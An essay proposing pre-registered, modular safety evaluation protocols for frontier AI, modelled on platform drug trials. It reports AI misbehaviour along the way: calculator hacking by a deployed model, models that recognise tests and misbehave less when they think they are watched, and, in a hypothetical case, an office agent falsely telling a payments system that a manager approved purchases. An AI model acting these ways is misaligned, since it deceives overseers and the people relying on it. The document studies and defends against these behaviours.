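Pre-registration means making a dated record of a study's questions, methods and analysis before collecting the data. Readers can then see which results the researchers planned to look for and which they noticed afterwards. The British government's AI Security Institute already works this way, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Before its testers get access to a model, they write and approve the tests, the scoring method and a draft of the report. They leave the final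 prompts and software settings open because they have to adapt these to the model, but they agree in advance how they will do so.

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) describes a general six-phase procedure, from setting goals to drawing conclusions. Evaluators register their plan after the third phase and complete the registration with a final report. They may depart from the plan if they explain why. Much of what they would register is not specific to one hazard. The same is true of many items in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote for chemical and biological tests. They want developers to report the exact model version, the number of test items, the uncertainty in the results, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

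Testers can set a statistical rule in advance for hazards that nobody has thought of. Before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved with real users, Williams and colleagues assumed that there would be at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour, and that their audit would catch any kind that occurred at least ten times in their sample of about 700,000 replies. They divided a 5% error allowance equally among the ten kinds, giving each 0.5%. A behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 replies should appear about 20 times in the sample, and the probability that it appears fewer than ten times is 0.5%. They found nothing new, so they could conclude with 95% confidence that no new kind occurred more often than once in 35,000 replies. This conclusion depends on the audit being as sensitive as they assumed, and calculator hacking is their only real test of that.

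The access testers need is harder to settle in advance, because it depends on the hazard. They can look for flattery through an ordinary chat window, but to find out whether a model tampers with files, they need to run it with the tools and permissions it will have in use. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time.

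The format of a test can also change its results. In a smaller experiment alongside the main study in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) replaced multiple choice with open-ended answers to the same questions. Most scores changed by about 5 to 20 percentage points, partly because the two formats needed different scoring methods. A general promise to follow good testing standards would leave the choice of format open.

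A protocol could deal with much of this by making wide access the default. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. OpenAI has begun to offer such access, and evaluators who have it would not have to negotiate again for each hazard. The protocol could also require every module to test the model in the form people will use.

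The plan would still not cover some hazards. REMAP-CAP's pandemic appendix would have been little use against Zika. Similarly, rules for testing unreleased models would do little about a harm that appears only after millions of people have used a model for months. Apart from such hazards, the first assumption is sound.

### Building a valid test before release

The AI Security Institute's testers can run automated tests within a few days and report within one to two weeks. If the results are worrying, closer testing takes another week or two, and full testing by experts can take several weeks. These times cover running tests, most of which already exist. Companies have taken months or more than a year to add new categories such as sycophancy and manipulation. Carro and colleagues say their procedure is poorly suited to very short timelines and does not cover in detail how to design new tests.

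A test can also be ready on time but measure the wrong thing. Gringras pre-registered a set of questions to measure sycophancy, then realised that they measured factual recall. Pre-registration had not prevented the mistake, though it made it visible. An addendum to the plan added a proper sycophancy test, and the original questions stayed in the study as a comparison with no safety content.

Reviewers therefore need a quick way to check whether a test is valid. One way is to try it on a model that developers have deliberately trained to misbehave and on one they have good reason to think is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains why both models are necessary. If a test has a 90% chance of drawing out harmful behaviour from a dangerous model and a 10% chance from a safe one, a clean result is nine times as likely from the safe model. If the chance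 for the safe model is instead 85%, a clean result is only one and a half times as likely from it, and five clean results in a row are weaker evidence of safety than one from the first test.

This check is weak because a model deliberately trained to misbehave may do so more crudely than one that picked up the habit by itself. Even a sound definition does not guarantee a good estimate. Williams and colleagues had a settled definition of calculator hacking by the time they tested GPT-5.4, but they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test setting and the real one.

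Testers can probably build a module in time if the misbehaviour shows up in a single reply or a simulated task and they can check it against a known answer, but probably not if the harm builds up over months or depends on how people respond. Because some hazards may not be testable before release, the protocol needs a rule for what happens when no valid test exists.

### Whether a module is faster to review

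Reviewers of a module would read a definition, a set of tests, a threshold and a planned response, but would not have to reconsider access, reporting or the general statistical rules. That should take less time than reviewing everything, but there is little direct evidence from AI evaluation, and the drug trials give only modest support. The FDA's waiting period is no shorter for a new substudy than for a new trial, and EU-SolidAct's second arm was approved more quickly partly because of an accelerated COVID-19 timetable.

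The saving is also likely to be small, because the parts that a module leaves out are mostly routine, and reviewers would probably have passed them quickly anyway. They would still have to review the parts that people argue about, such as whether a test for manipulation really measures manipulation. Reviewers who see one module at a time may also miss problems that arise between modules, such as two that count the same failures.

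A standing protocol would save more time in preparation than in formal review. Evaluators would already have contracts, secure computers, access to the model and software for running tests, and reviewers could comment on a draft while testers were still trying it out. Preparation also took up most of the time STAMPEDE's team needed to add abiraterone. The third assumption is probably true, but a protocol that relied mainly on faster review would bring less benefit than hoped.

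### Keeping the developer from delaying or weakening a test

Developers have reasons to make their models look good. Carro and colleagues point out that a developer can report only the tests on which its model does well, compare it with rivals only when the comparison is favourable, or choose the most flattering measure. Rules for admitting new hazards would give developers another opportunity to make their models look good. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires a hazard to be measurable before the company tracks it, and staff could argue in good faith for months about whether a new hazard is measurable.

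The most useful protection would be to start a hold when somebody reports a credible signal, before anyone has admitted the hazard. The developer would then lose time by delaying. Independent reviewers would decide whether to open a module, and would only have to reproduce the behaviour and describe a plausible way for it to cause harm. A missed deadline would have to leave the hold in place, whereas a drug sponsor can usually go ahead if the FDA doesn't respond.

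Other rules would make it harder to weaken the test itself. *STREAM* asks developers to state what results would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and reviewers could require that statement before the final test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a check on whether designers registered their plan before building the test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) calls for researchers to disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried. Trying many versions isn't necessarily wrong, but it lets a researcher pick the one that gives the expected answer.

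*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes that every audit of an AI system that does research should use up part of an error allowance fixed beforehand, even if nobody finishes the audit. If the same rule applied to hazard tests, a developer could not start five tests and report only the one that the model passed.

None of this binds a company that controls the model, the computers and the release date. It could leave a voluntary protocol, give evaluators a different version of the model, or train the model on material resembling the test. Embedded evaluators would be more likely to notice, and in Europe, the European Commission can demand information and impose fines. But the fourth assumption fails unless somebody outside the company can keep the hold in place.

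Holds could also discourage staff from reporting what they find. Limiting each hold to the uses that could lead to the harm would reduce this reluctance, and evaluators with access to training records could look for signs of a hazard themselves.

### False alarms and missed failures

False alarms add up across modules, as false positives do across the drugs in a platform trial. If a safe model goes through twelve independent modules, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm, and therefore of an unnecessary hold.

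Making each test stricter reduces false alarms but misses more real problems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI on people. That level may suit announcing a discovery, but it is riskier for a safety alarm. The table assumes that, at the 5% level, each test has a 90% chance of detecting a problem of the size that matters.

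| Rule for raising an alarm | At least one false alarm in 12 modules | Chance of detecting a real problem |
|---|---|---|
| One test at 5% | 46% | 90% |
| One test at 0.5% | 6% | 64% |
| A test at 5%, then a second at 5% with new prompts if the first raises an alarm | 3% | 81% |

Repeating the test is better than the stricter single test on both counts. It also adds little work, because a safe model would trigger a second test in fewer than one of the twelve modules on average. The AI Security Institute's testers already follow up worrying automated results with closer testing. However, the calculation assumes that errors in the two tests are independent, which may not hold if the same faulty grader marks both.

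A test with no failures can also mislead. A model that passes all 300 of 300 independent trials could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. Kaur calculates that ruling out a 1% rate with a 5% chance of error takes at least 299 trials without a failure. Ruling out lower rates takes far more trials.

| True failure rate | Chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
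|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 29,956 |

A failure rate of 0.1% would go undetected about three times in four, yet it would produce 1,000 failures in a million uses. The figures also assume that every trial adds new information. If the 300 prompts are 30 situations, each reworded ten times, and the model always responds alike to the rewordings, a result with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

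Testers cannot solve the problem for the rarest and worst harms by adding prompts. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Testers would have to search for it deliberately. If they find it and can reproduce it, they will know that the model can fail this way, but not how often ordinary users would encounter the failure.

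### The reference model as a control

A standing protocol for AI would have one advantage over a drug trial, because testers who add a module can run it on a stored older model the same day, with the same prompts and grader. Trialists who add an outcome cannot go back and measure it in patients treated years ago. Patients can sometimes re-enroll in a master protocol, as *Evolving Longitudinal Patient Histories and Re-enrollment in Master Protocol Trials* (2026) discusses, but by then they are older, and their illness and treatment may have changed.

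Medical researchers can get part of the same advantage when the treatment is an AI model. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes running a new model on the records of patients from an earlier trial. Researchers can reuse a patient's recorded outcome if the new model gives the same advice as the earlier one, provided that patients would have had comparable care and results in the new trial. They can't do this when the advice differs, because the outcome under the new model's advice is unknown.

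Rerunning the older reference model also shows whether the hazard is new. If that model fails just as often, the hazard already exists in a model the public uses, and holding back the new model will not remove it. But doing no worse than the reference model is not enough for the new model to pass, because nobody had tested the reference model for this hazard when it was released.

The comparison is fair only if testers rerun the old model instead of looking up its old scores. Williams and colleagues had to recalculate GPT-5's results because OpenAI had since changed its graders. They also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation.

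Testers must also have kept more than the trained network, because a model's behaviour depends on its instructions, tools and safety filters too. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts on randomised studies of how AI changes people's performance. Changes to a model during a study were among the difficulties, and one remedy they describe is to keep fixed, numbered versions.

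Fixed versions do not solve the problem when the outcome depends on people. Suppose a module measures how much a model helps novices plan a cyberattack. Testers can store the model, but novices become better at using AI over time, and even those in the control group may have access to other AI tools. The testers would therefore need to recruit new people for both groups, just as a trialist would.

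Newer models may also be better at recognising tests. Suppose two models misbehave 10% of the time when they don't recognise a situation as a test, and never when they do. If the older one recognises 20% of tests and the newer one 60%, their measured failure rates will be 8% and 4%. The newer model will look twice as safe, though it is no safer in real use. This is the same problem as a time trend that differs between arms, and rerunning the reference model does not remove it.

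The risk is greatest with conventional tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, it identified at least 98.9% of the conventional tests and mislabelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. It labelled simulated conversations as tests at a rate much closer to that for real ones. This is a good reason to build modules from realistic material, although recognising a test does not always change how a model behaves.

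### An invented hazard, from first signal to release

Suppose a company is training a model to do office work, including buying supplies, and plans to release it on 1 June 2027. An engineer notices that the model sometimes tells the payments system that a manager has approved a purchase when nobody has. The company has no hazard category for false approvals.

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The engineer reports three false approvals in 2,000 training transcripts. A hold begins. The company may continue training and testing the model in isolation, but may not release it or connect it to real payments. |
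| 4 March | Independent reviewers reproduce the behaviour and open a module. |
| 18 March | Testers submit the module, with a record of every prompt and scenario they tried. |
| 31 March | After requesting changes and checking that the test is valid, the reviewers approve the module and freeze it. |
| 7 April | The new model makes false approvals in 24 of 3,000 scenarios, and the reference model in one. The hold continues. |
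| 5 May | The company finishes retraining the model. |
| 12 May | The retrained model makes no false approvals in 3,000 new scenarios. |
| 20 May | The reviewers lift the hold, with conditions. |

Each scenario is a simulated office with a record of who has approved what, so a computer can check the model's claims against it. To check that the test is valid, the reviewers try it on a copy of the model that developers have trained to invent approvals and on an older model that cannot contact the payments system. They also ask for scenarios in which the manager is away, because that was true in all three original cases.

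The reviewers set the highest acceptable failure rate at 0.2% because they judged that customers' ordinary payment checks could cope with that. This limit can't be derived from statistics alone. To pass, a model's failure rate must be below the limit with 95% confidence, which allows at most one failure in 3,000 scenarios.

A model with a true rate of exactly 0.2% would have a 1.7% chance of passing by luck. If the company could retrain and try again without limit, some unsafe version would eventually pass, so the module allows only three attempts. This limits the chance that a model with a 0.2% rate ever passes to about 5%. A model with a true rate of 0.01% would pass on its first attempt 96% of the time. Each attempt uses new scenarios, since the company might otherwise train the model on the ones it had failed.

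Despite the clean result on 12 May, the failure rate could still be about 0.1%, or 100 false approvals in 100,000 purchases. The reviewers therefore require a person to confirm large payments, and apply the same frozen test to a sample of real purchases after release. The process takes 80 days and finishes before the planned release date only because the engineer noticed the problem three months ahead and the first round of retraining worked.

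Suppose the engineer had noticed a hazard that was harder to measure, such as staff no longer checking the model's work after trying it for several weeks. Testers could not simulate that in a month. If the reviewers had no valid test by 31 March, the lack of a result would not count as a pass. The company could ask to release the model with restrictions, such as limiting it to tasks in which a second person already checks the work. The reviewers would have to agree that the restriction would prevent the harm, and the company would have to run a study with real users before lifting it. If no restriction would work, the hold would continue, and the reviewers would reconsider it every 30 days and publish their reasons.
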